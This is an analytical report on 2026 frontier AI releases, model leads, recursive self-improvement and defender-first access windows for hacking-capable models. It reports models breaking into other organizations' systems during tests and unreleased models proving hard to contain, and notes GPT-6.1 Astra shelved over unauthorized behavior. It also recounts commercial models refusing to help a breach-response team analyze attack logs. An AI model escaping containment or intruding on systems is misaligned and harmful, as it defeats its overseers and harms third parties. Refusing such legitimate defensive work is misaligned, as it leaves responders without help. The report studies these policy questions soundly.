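Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate whether AI progress has reached what they call self-sustaining acceleration. At that point, better AI would make AI research go faster and faster even if companies added no more people or computing power. They conclude that progress probably hasn't reached that point, although AI's effect on the speed of research is getting stronger.

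They describe a loop in which better algorithms make a model more capable, the model adds to the company's research effort, and the extra effort produces still better algorithms. Progress keeps accelerating only if each cycle returns more than went into it. They measure this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines each model's results on many tests into one score.

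Past data suggest that research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have each roughly tripled every year, so doubling research effort should eventually double efficiency. That would add about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. The loop therefore sustains itself if a model that scores 4.5 points higher doubles research effort, which requires each point to increase effort by about 15%.

The actual figure seems to be lower than 15%. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with early 2025, when studies had not shown clear gains from AI and the best Claude model scored 16 points lower than Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, while 15% per point would have required a more than ninefold gain. The true figure may be well below 9%, because people tend to overestimate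 how much AI helps them and because their labor is only one part of research.

But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the most recent points may have added more than the earlier ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In an Anthropic test of decisions that come up in AI research, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI's figure measures how much it uses AI, not how much research that use produces, and both companies are describing their own products. Still, Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

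They also give reasons why it might not happen. AI researchers may need more computing power for experiments than a company has, or they may find the easy improvements first and then slow down. Or AI may improve rapidly only at tasks where a computer can easily check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. This last case would still matter for the balance of power, because a company far ahead in programming could have a large advantage in hacking even if its AI were ordinary in most other ways.

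A lead can also grow when the loop is too weak to sustain itself. If each ECI point adds 9%, a company whose private model is 8 points better than anything its rivals can use gets about twice as much research effort from the same people and hardware. The advantage would be smaller if 9% is an overestimate, but even a temporary advantage can widen a lead. In the example, Alder's lead tripled in six months. So the finding that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining is only partly reassuring about the balance among companies.

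Releasing a model may help the leading developer stay ahead, because it can spend the revenue on more computing power and data to improve its next model. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as another feedback loop and say it is obviously already operating within individual companies. A release narrows the lead only if rivals gain more from using the model than its developer gains from selling it.

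### How large are the leads now?

No released model has led for long since GPT-4. GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. These figures are for models, so a company that replaces its own top model shortens the median without losing its lead.

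Some of the leads are also tiny. When Claude Fable 5 became the first Anthropic model since 2024 to top the index, it beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160, ProPakistani reported. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, according to Epoch AI, so one point equals less than a month of progress. The lead is also well within the margin of error, since Epoch's May estimate for GPT-5.5 Pro had a range of about 156 to 167.

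Open-weight models are further behind. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The average lag was four months, up from three in an earlier study of 2023 to 2025. This method favors open-weight models, because they only had to be plausibly as good as the older model. When Epoch required the open-weight model to score higher, the lag rose to six months. The average gap of 8 points also corresponds to about six months of progress at the recent rate.

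The gap between the United States and China is larger. Epoch AI found that every model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models were on average seven months behind, with a range of four to 14 months. So the assumption of close rivals fits the leading American companies better than it fits the two countries. But an ordinary user can get fairly close to the frontier. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind.

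These figures don't measure the leader's full lead, because they cover only models that outsiders have been able to test. Epoch warns that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so the gap between closed and open models may be larger than it estimates. Measuring from release dates can also understate a lead, since OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it.

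Suppose Alder's private model is a year ahead of anything Birch has. Whenever Birch takes first place on the index, Alder releases something just good enough to take it back. Outsiders would see two companies trading the lead every few weeks, which is roughly what the index shows now. The index would instead exaggerate Alder's lead if Alder released its models immediately and Birch kept its best one private.

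Measuring the real lead would require knowing when each company first used each model internally and how much that model contributed to research. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish some of this, including how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI, and what share of their technical advances AI produces. Without such data, the publicly available figures could become less reliable just as the lead starts to grow, because a company whose private model has begun to speed up its research has a new reason not to release it.

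## How did developers and governments release the strongest models in 2026?

In 2026 the strongest AI models often reached the public late, in a restricted version, or not at all. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first to limit a release, a decision it made by itself in the spring. The US government intervened in two launches in the summer. By December Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back finished models, and DeepSeek had announced when it would withhold its model weights.

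### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on February 24. On April 7 the company announced that it was giving the model to selected partners through Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had an equally good tool. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of news and mostly hostile commentary, Anthropic did not offer the model to the public because it thought the model's skill at finding and exploiting such flaws made it too dangerous. The repost also reports that a group on the chat service Discord got into the model on the first day. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post also critical of Anthropic, reports unauthorized access on the day of the announcement.

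On June 9, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview. By then, Anthropic's staff had been able to use Mythos Preview for 105 days. OpenAI had kept GPT-4 internal for longer before releasing it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on X in October that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches quotes him. This is plausible if he meant the lead customers could see. But Anthropic could use the model in its own research during the delay, while rivals could not buy access to it or train on its outputs. The delay reduced Anthropic's sales, but it need not have reduced its lead in capability.

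### Export controls and approved customers

Anthropic also released Claude Mythos 5 in June, to a narrower group of users than Fable 5. It then had to suspend both models for about 18 days under US export controls, which let the government require a license before certain technology goes abroad. A product that anyone can sign up for usually has foreign users from the first day, so export rules can interrupt an ordinary launch. Anthropic could suspend the models only because it had not published their weights.

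On June 25, 16 days after the release of Fable 5, Washenko (2026) reported OpenAI's plan for GPT-5.6 in *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*, under the line "So much for voluntary review." The government approved access to the model customer by customer, and OpenAI opened it to the public on July 9.

These two weeks were a short wait compared with the 105 days Anthropic had imposed on its own. Intervening before a launch is also less disruptive than suspending a product people already use. But by approving customers one at a time, officials chose which businesses got a head start over their competitors. A developer may also find it hard to refuse a voluntary review when the government could use export controls instead.

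### One model, two products

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1. Mythos 5.1 uses the same underlying model but has different safeguards and goes to fewer customers. Freedom Bunker describes the next version, Mythos 5.2, as available only to organizations that Anthropic has vetted.

A developer can sell one model in two versions because many safeguards are separate from the model. Misuse classifiers, for instance, are smaller programs that check requests and answers for signs of harm and can block them. A security engineer might ask for code that exploits a flaw in a hospital's record system to test the hospital's defenses, but a criminal could send the same request. A developer that knows nothing about the person asking has to treat both alike, so its public version should refuse. If the developer has checked who the customer is and why they need the code, it can let the same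 model answer.

This arrangement lets a developer release most of a model's abilities while withholding the most dangerous ones. The developer can later relax a restriction for one group at a time without training anything new. OpenAI has done something similar with GPT-6 Astra, whose public version refuses advanced requests about hacking.

It also means that people can no longer tell from a release date which abilities they have received. Users of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same model, but only one group may be able to use it to attack a network. The gap between the abilities available inside a developer and those available to the public can therefore remain wide in hacking after it has closed in writing or office work.

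If users of the public version bypass the classifiers, they get much of what the developer meant to reserve for vetted customers. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without any of these outer safeguards. Anthropic's delays in November were mostly about these two weaknesses.

### September: Astra and Argon

Over the summer, OpenAI (July 21), Anthropic (July 30), Meta (August 5) and Google (September 18) disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In the spring, the main worry about releasing Mythos Preview had been what people might do with it. Now companies also had to consider what a model might do without being asked. Choosing customers carefully helps prevent misuse, but those customers may still be unable to control the model.

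OpenAI said on August 7 that it could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra, and it paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet stricter controls. On September 3 it began giving Astra to a limited set of organizations and promised paying ChatGPT users access over the following days. Staff had therefore been working with the model for at least 27 days before the first customers got it, and probably longer, because August 7 is only the date of OpenAI's statement.

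OpenAI halted the rollout of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, on September 28 after its researchers raised safety concerns. The model had reached only OpenAI's own staff, and the company had planned a public release in October. KTVU reports that OpenAI wanted to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behavior. On September 30, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access at first.

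Developers kept releasing other models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and OpenAI presented GPT-6 Sol minutes later, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic then released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Dianne Penn, who manages Anthropic's research products, defended the company's launches to CNBC, saying, "We called for pacing, not pausing."

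### November: both leaders hold back

On November 24, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released. She had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. According to them, many employees no longer believed that anyone could release these models safely, and the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some people at the companies wanted to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

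Mills doesn't name these sources, and people who fear a technology are more likely to talk to a reporter about it. But the companies had already shown some of what their unreleased models could do. An Anthropic mathematician had used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and OpenAI had used another to help prove hundreds of mathematical results. Neither company denied the report in the replies that Mills quotes. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

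Six days later, Amodei announced several delays in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. News reports sometimes ran them together:

- Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. It gave no end date.
- It had limited the use of one frontier model by its own staff while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- It had moved the start of pretraining (the first main stage of training) for its next model from November to January, to protect the weights better and improve alignment, meaning how well the model's behavior fits human intentions and values.

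The "six weeks" in the headlines refers only to the pretraining delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, applies it to the public release, but in the passage he quotes, Amodei sets no date for resuming releases. Scripps News distinguishes the pretraining delay from the pause in releases.

Pausing releases widens the gap between a company's internal models and its public ones if the company keeps using and improving its models. Limiting internal use makes the withheld model less useful to the company, and delaying pretraining postpones an even stronger one. Anthropic did all three, so it wasn't simply keeping its best AI for itself. It also announced that it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research to improve later ones.

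Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to recover some of the lost time, though "far from all", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). The forecasting model Lifland (2026) used in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* gives a delay to dangerous capabilities of only two or three days, though he thinks that is slightly too low.

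Anthropic may have given up more by reassigning staff than by delaying the release. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of engineers and researchers to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. These people came from the teams that build its models, so the transfers could slow development after January as well.

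OpenAI published the essay *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and wants every frontier developer to promise the same.

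OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. A perplexity of eight means that the model is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. OpenAI also decided to publish its own progress on this measure. If the figures include unreleased models, outsiders could see the gap between internal and public models widen without access to the internal ones. However, perplexities are only comparable when developers test on the same text in the same way. Tech Trenches points out that the proposal contains no numerical threshold, timetable or body to enforce it.

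### DeepSeek's conditions for open weights

DeepSeek, which built its reputation by publishing weights, released a 12-page policy on December 3 that keeps open weights as its normal practice but allows exceptions (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026). Under the policy, DeepSeek assesses four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the AI. It then compares the new model with what other developers have already built (程, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, 2026).

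| DeepSeek's level | How the model compares with others | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | The usual checks |
| L2 | At least as strong as the best open-weight model, but weaker than frontier models | A further risk assessment and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | As strong as frontier models, or stronger, in at least one area of risk | Evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

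If DeepSeek can't show such a margin, Inc. Russia reports, it may delay the model, replace it with another version or limit some of the model's abilities. It may also publish L2 models in stages. DeepSeek judges access through its website and API separately, so it can sell access to a model while withholding the weights. When DeepSeek published the policy, it had not withheld any model under it.

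A model's level can change when other companies release models. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test and the best closed models score 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 65 is at L2. If another Chinese company then publishes the weights of a model that scores 70, DeepSeek's model drops to L1, although it is no less dangerous. This is partly reasonable, because withholding a weaker model does little good once a stronger one is available for download. But if every developer reasoned this way, the least cautious one would set the standard for all.

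The top level works similarly. When closed models improve, an L3 model can become an L2 model, which makes its weights easier to publish. DeepSeek's open releases would then tend to trail the best closed models, which is fairly close to what supporters of small steps want. A pause by the American companies would narrow that gap, and DeepSeek would reach L3 sooner if it compares its models only with those that outsiders can use.

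### The dates side by side

"Unknown" in this table means no exact date is publicly established. Where only the latest possible starting date is known, day counts start from that date.

| Model | First known internal use | Limited release | Public release | Who decided | Stated reason | Days between stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24 | April 7 | None | Anthropic | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | 42, internal to limited |
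| Claude Fable 5 | Unknown | Unknown | June 9, later suspended for about 18 days | Anthropic for the release, US government for the suspension | Export controls | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Unknown | June, day unknown, later suspended for about 18 days | None | Anthropic for the release, US government for the suspension | Export controls | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6 | Unknown | Late June, day unknown (plan reported June 25) | July 9 | OpenAI, with the US government approving customers | Government review | About 14, limited to public |
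| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Unknown | Mythos 5.1: unknown | Fable 5.1: September 1 | Anthropic | Different safeguards for different users | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra | By August 7 | September 3 | September, day unknown | OpenAI | Hacking ability | At least 27, internal to limited |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown | None | Planned for October, shelved September 28 | OpenAI | Unauthorized behavior | None |
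| Gemini 4 Argon | Unknown | September 30 | Unknown | Google | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Unknown | Mythos 5.2: November 9 | Fable 5.2: November 9 | Anthropic | Different safeguards for different users | Unknown |
| Anthropic's newer frontier models | Unknown | Unknown | Paused, announced November 30 | Anthropic | Misuse classifiers not yet good enough | Unknown |

Mythos Preview is the only one of these models with an exact date for its first internal use. Outsiders cannot work out how long company staff had the other models before customers did.

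### Did the public's steps get smaller or larger?

The time between releases got shorter. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 84 days after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 69 days after that, with Opus 5.5 in between. But a shorter interval can bring just as much progress if development speeds up. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, 69 days would bring as much progress as 138 days did before. METR's estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.3 to three times, and Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

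After months of waiting for a Mythos-class model, the public got only a small jump in June, at least on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Fable 5 scored one point higher than GPT-5.5 Pro. At the recent rate of progress, 105 days should add roughly four points, but OpenAI had already given the public most of that gain. Close rivals are supposed to make steps smaller in this way. The index is a combined score, however, so it could hide a much bigger jump in hacking ability.

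That protection was weaker by late November. If Mills's sources are right, Anthropic and OpenAI were both holding back models far stronger than their public ones, so neither was giving the public a match for the other's unreleased model. Google was still releasing models, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had published Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. Freedom Bunker puts that model 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one index. Google and Moonshot can keep the public close to what Anthropic and OpenAI have already released, but to close the remaining gap they would have to release models as strong as the unreleased ones.

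Public releases therefore seem to have advanced in fairly small steps through most of 2026, but the next step is likely to be larger. Anthropic could still avoid a large step by first releasing a weaker version of its new model or by keeping the model's most dangerous abilities restricted.

### Who gained control over timing?

The US government showed in June and July that it could delay a frontier model by two or three weeks. It used export controls and customer approvals rather than a law written for AI releases. In the autumn, the companies again made the main decisions themselves. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Google restricted Argon, and Anthropic paused its releases. Anthropic and other companies also signed an agreement with President Trump, but Scripps News describes it as a commitment to police themselves.

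Some people inside the companies also gained influence. OpenAI's researchers helped to stop GPT-6.1 Astra. DeepSeek assigned its ethics committee to oversee its new policy. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. But these people work for the developers, whose executives can overrule or replace them.

Amodei's essay asks for the government to have the power to block both public releases and internal frontier models that pose an unacceptable risk. Tech Trenches contrasts this with a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have gone to court to stop a model, and it would have had to show an immediate danger that the model would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The essay may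 reflect a change of mind, or Anthropic may have asked for less in a bill it expected to get passed.

Until such a law exists, outsiders mostly have to take a developer's word for when it trained a model and why it waited. Tech Trenches complains of this in Anthropic's pretraining delay, because nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the run begin. Its author still believes that Anthropic did postpone something. The company had already told investors on October 26, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement there could have brought legal penalties.

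## Who should get a new model first, and for how long?

When Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, it created a defender-first window, a period when selected defenders have a model and the public does not. The idea comes from software security, where a program's developer usually hears about a flaw before the public does.

### Why the vendor hears first

A researcher who finds a flaw in a web browser usually tells the browser's maker privately and publishes after a deadline. If she published immediately, attackers could use the flaw before the maker had a fix. If she promised never to publish, the maker would have little reason to hurry, and somebody else might find the flaw in the meantime. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the partner program, describes the conventional deadline as 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if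 one is ready sooner, so that users have time to update.

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, name three conditions for this to work. Attackers must not already know about the flaw. The maker must be able to patch it before others rediscover it. And attackers must need a fairly long time to work out the flaw from the patch, which they can do by comparing the old and new versions of the program. AI makes all three conditions less likely to hold. Anyone with a good enough model can search for the same flaw cheaply, and the time needed to turn a patch into an attack has dropped from days or weeks to hours.

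Landolt and colleagues therefore want to give defenders a head start with the model itself. Large developers' safety policies mostly cover whether to release a model, while the question here is how long defenders should have it before everyone else.

### A race in weekly rounds

In Landolt and colleagues' model, a developer first commits to a window, and a defender and an attacker then compete over up to three software flaws for 48 weekly rounds. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the others respond.

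The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Each step takes at least a week, and all except shipping can fail and need another attempt. Users then install the patch gradually over nine weeks, based on an industry average of 63 days for fixing a flaw. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit (a working attack). After the patch ships, the attacker can also build an exploit by studying it. The attacker can use an exploit every week, but it does less damage as more users update. Each side can work on only one flaw per week.

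The developer's choice determines which model each side has:

- With an immediate public release, both sides have the new model from the first week.
- With a window of W weeks, the defender has the new model from the start. The attacker has the previous generation until week W and the new model after that.
- With an embargo, both sides have the previous generation for all 48 weeks.

Landolt and colleagues work backwards from the last week to find the best strategy for each side. They do this for every possible window and pick the one with the highest payoff for the developer:

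developer's payoff = defender's welfare − (delay cost per week × weeks withheld from the attacker).

The defender's welfare is the damage from attacks plus a small penalty for each action the defender takes, expressed as a negative number. One unit is the damage one flaw does in a week when nobody has installed a patch. The delay penalty is 0.05 units per week.

### Equal access helps the attacker more

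The model depends on how likely each side is to complete a step in a given week. The table below gives these rates for three of the five AI models that Landolt and colleagues considered. Its last two columns, calculated from the rates, show how long each side would need on average for a single flaw if the attacker did not wait for a patch.

| AI model | Find a flaw | Build an exploit | Write a patch | Test a patch | Weeks until an exploit | Weeks until a patch ships |
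|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7% | 4% | 9% | 12% | 39 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22% | 14% | 24% | 29% | 12 | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 31% | 26% | 31% | 37% | 7 | 10 |

If both sides always have the same AI model, attack frequency rises from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Mythos Preview. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, in which both sides become more capable but the defender's welfare hardly changes, going from −13.79 to −13.22.

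They attribute this to the defender's longer list of steps, but the defender has the same steps with GPT-4o and still ships a patch four weeks before the attacker has an exploit. The attacker finishes first with Mythos Preview partly because the chance of building an exploit is more than six times as high as with GPT-4o, while the chance of testing a patch successfully is only three times as high. Users also take nine weeks to install a patch however good the AI is. If future models improve patching more than exploitation, equal access could become much less harmful.

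With an early-access window, the defender uses Mythos Preview while the attacker uses Opus 4.6. According to the table, the defender then takes about 10 weeks and the attacker about 12, so the defender usually finishes first. In the full model, keeping the attacker one generation behind raises the defender's welfare from −13.22 to −9.47.

With two flaws, the developer's best window is 24 rounds, or about 168 days. Compared with immediate release, it raises the defender's welfare by 3.48 units and lowers attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27. Subtracting the delay penalty of 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 units leaves a net gain of about 2.3. With one flaw, the best window is only 12 rounds. More flaws take longer because the defender can work on only one at a time. An embargo does worse than the best window because it also keeps the better model from the defender.

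### Where the numbers came from

Landolt and colleagues got the weekly rates in the table from a panel of five simulated experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, all played by the same language model, GPT-5.1. The panel read test results and developers' reports on the AI models, then estimated how often each step would succeed in a week. This is a reasonable way to fill in numbers that nobody has measured, but the five experts probably share many of the same mistakes because one model played them all.

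Landolt and colleagues varied the rates at random within the range of the panel's disagreement. Some window beat immediate release in 95% of 150 trials for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, and in 80% to 87% for the other steps between models. The result therefore held in most trials despite disagreement among the five simulated experts, but this test would not reveal an error that all five made.

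Landolt and colleagues also chose the delay cost instead of measuring it. They tried a range of costs on an invented example, found the band in which the best window was neither zero nor the maximum, and picked a value inside it. A medium-length window for Mythos Preview is therefore unsurprising. Some window was better than immediate release at every cost they examined, but the best length changed with the cost. For that reason, the 168 days are not a recommendation for a real release, and Landolt and colleagues don't present them as one.

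A more basic assumption is that attackers cannot get a comparable model until the developer releases one. This could fail if a rival publishes such a model first, or if attackers steal the weights, buy access through someone else or gain access without permission, as outsiders reportedly did with Mythos Preview.

### Whom does withholding delay?

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) starts from the problem that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get something similar. A foreign intelligence agency may have several other ways while a small hospital has none, so withholding could delay the hospital's defenders more than the attackers it is meant to stop.

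Commey divides attackers into sophisticated ones, who will look for a substitute if they can't have the model, and opportunistic ones, who will misuse a model only if it is easy to get. In his baseline, sophisticated attackers need about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and ordinary defenders need about 1.43 years. After a year of withholding, 61% of the sophisticated attackers would have a substitute, compared with 50% of the defenders. Releasing the model at the start would have given it to the remaining 39% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of defenders, so the defenders would have gained more.

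If defenders find substitutes faster than attackers, release helps attackers more than defenders. In one of Commey's examples, it adds 3.7 times as much capability to attackers as to defenders. Even when sophisticated attackers gain little, opportunistic ones may gain a lot because they had no substitute.

### The chance of a real head start

For a defender-first window to give a head start, the selected defenders must have their protection working before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Commey derives the chance of this from three numbers:

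- μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection. They take 1/μ years on average.
- λ is the rate at which sophisticated attackers find a substitute. They take 1/λ years on average.
- τ is the length of the window in years.

Both rates stay constant over time. The chance that the defenders have not finished by time t is then e^(−μt), and the chance that they finish in the next short moment dt is μe^(−μt)dt. The chance that attackers still have no substitute at time t is e^(−λt). If the two are independent, the chance that the defenders finish at that moment and are ahead of the attackers is

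μe^(−μt) × e^(−λt) dt = μe^(−(μ+λ)t) dt.

Adding this up over every moment from 0 to τ gives

chance of a head start = μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ)).

The first factor is the chance that the defenders beat the attackers with no time limit. The second accounts for the public release at time τ.

In Commey's baseline, μ is 2.5 and λ is 0.95, so defenders take about five months on average and attackers take just over a year. A one-year window then gives

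2.5/3.45 × (1 − e^(−3.45)) ≈ 0.725 × 0.968 ≈ 0.70.

Now suppose defenders take two years on average (μ = 0.5) and attackers take three months (λ = 4). The same window gives

0.5/4.5 × (1 − e^(−4.5)) ≈ 0.111 × 0.989 ≈ 0.11.

A longer window would hardly help in either case. Even if the developer never released the model, the chances would rise only to 0.72 and 0.11. The developer could improve them further only by helping defenders work faster or by making substitutes harder to get, for example by protecting its weights.

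Commey's baseline may overestimate how long attackers need to get an adequate substitute for the new model. He reports tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which the best open-weight models performed as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If attackers needed five and a half months on average, the chance that defenders get a head start in a one-year window would fall from 0.70 to about 0.53. But Commey points out that matching an older model on a test doesn't prove that attackers have an adequate substitute. Open weights would also help defenders who weren't given early access.

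### Is it better to publish the weights?

Commey compares four policies. Under controlled access, people can use the model only through the developer's servers or with the developer's approval. Under a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model before the developer publishes the weights. Under the other two policies, the developer publishes the weights immediately, either with safeguards that make the model refuse harmful requests or with minimal restrictions.

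Each policy's score is its benefits minus the harm from attacks and misuse. Open weights get an additional one-time deduction because their release can't be reversed. In the baseline, removable safeguards still prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse, but they make the model 13% less useful for defense.

Nobody has measured most of these quantities, so Commey tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs and recorded which policy scored highest in each. He then repeated this with narrower and wider input ranges. Reach is the share of the defending population that a policy serves.

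| Policy | Defensive reach | Best policy, original ranges | Best policy, wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | 0.18 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Defender-first window, then safeguarded open weights | 0.48 during the window | 31.3% | about 24% |
| Safeguarded open weights at once | 1.00 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Minimally restricted open weights at once | 1.00 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The 43.6% is the share of Commey's chosen combinations in which publishing safeguarded weights won, not the probability that it is the right policy. The shares change a lot when he changes the ranges. Controlled access wins only 7.7% of combinations with the narrower ranges but almost ties for first place with the wider ones. The defender-first window came first in 642 combinations, but in 118 of them it led by less than 0.01 units, compared with a typical winning margin of 0.23.

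The way the shares change is more informative. Controlled access wins 2.5% of the combinations in which opportunistic misuse is least harmful and 38.2% of those in which it is most harmful. The share for safeguarded open weights rises from 26.8% to 60.4% as the contribution of many independent defenders grows. When attackers find substitutes faster, the share for controlled access only falls from 25.3% to 12.9%.

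Two fixed assumptions favor openness. Commey always gives open weights larger general benefits, such as privacy and competition, than the other policies, and varies only the size of the difference. He also keeps each policy's reach constant. A window that covered nearly all important software might do much better than one with a reach of 0.48, but none of his combinations includes such a window.

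In the baseline, the defender-first window scores best by a small margin (−1.067, against −1.112 for safeguarded open weights) and lasts 1.72 years. This is far longer than Landolt and colleagues' 24 weeks, but defenders gain most of their head start in the first year. The remaining months probably help mainly by delaying opportunistic misuse and the irreversible release of the weights. Commey warns against treating the 1.72-year figure as advice, because it is close to the two-year maximum he imposed.

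Commey's best practical argument for open weights comes from the 2026 breach of Hugging Face. The company's response team wanted AI help analyzing more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commercial models refused because the material contained real attack commands, so the team ran the open-weight model GLM 5.2 on its own machines, which also kept sensitive evidence inside the company. This is only one case, and a developer could meet the same need with a special mode for verified emergency responders, which he also suggests.

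### What Mozilla found

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with the model. Earlier work with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to fixes for 22 in Firefox 148. Mozilla concludes that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". A program has a finite number of flaws, so attackers lose their advantage if defenders can find them all cheaply.

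Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Its April releases fixed 423 security bugs in total, compared with about 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code.

The difference between 22 and 271 doesn't reflect the change of model alone, because Mozilla had also built a system that ran many copies of a model in parallel, had each one test suspected bugs by running code, and removed duplicates. Mozilla developed this system with publicly available models, so the system was ready when Mythos Preview arrived. A high-severity bug also isn't necessarily enough for an attack, since attackers usually need to combine several bugs to get through Firefox's layers of protection. Mozilla saw the model fail repeatedly against a defense that its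 engineers had added earlier.

Mozilla is close to an ideal recipient. It controls its own code, has an experienced security team and releases new versions often, so its μ, in Commey's terms, is high.

### Volunteers are slower

Many open-source projects depend on volunteers, who have had much more trouble keeping up. By May 22, Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 flaws of high or critical severity, and they had patched 75. For flaws of every severity, Openwall (2026) quotes Anthropic's dashboard as listing 1,596 reported and 97 patched. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic said that the 90-day period had only begun and that it was probably missing some patches, but admitted that it was adding to the load on already overworked maintainers.

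Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complains that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. The post also denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models, which is hard to reconcile with independent tests cited in a later study by Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London. In those tests, Mythos Preview was well ahead of the public models at finding and exploiting flaws.

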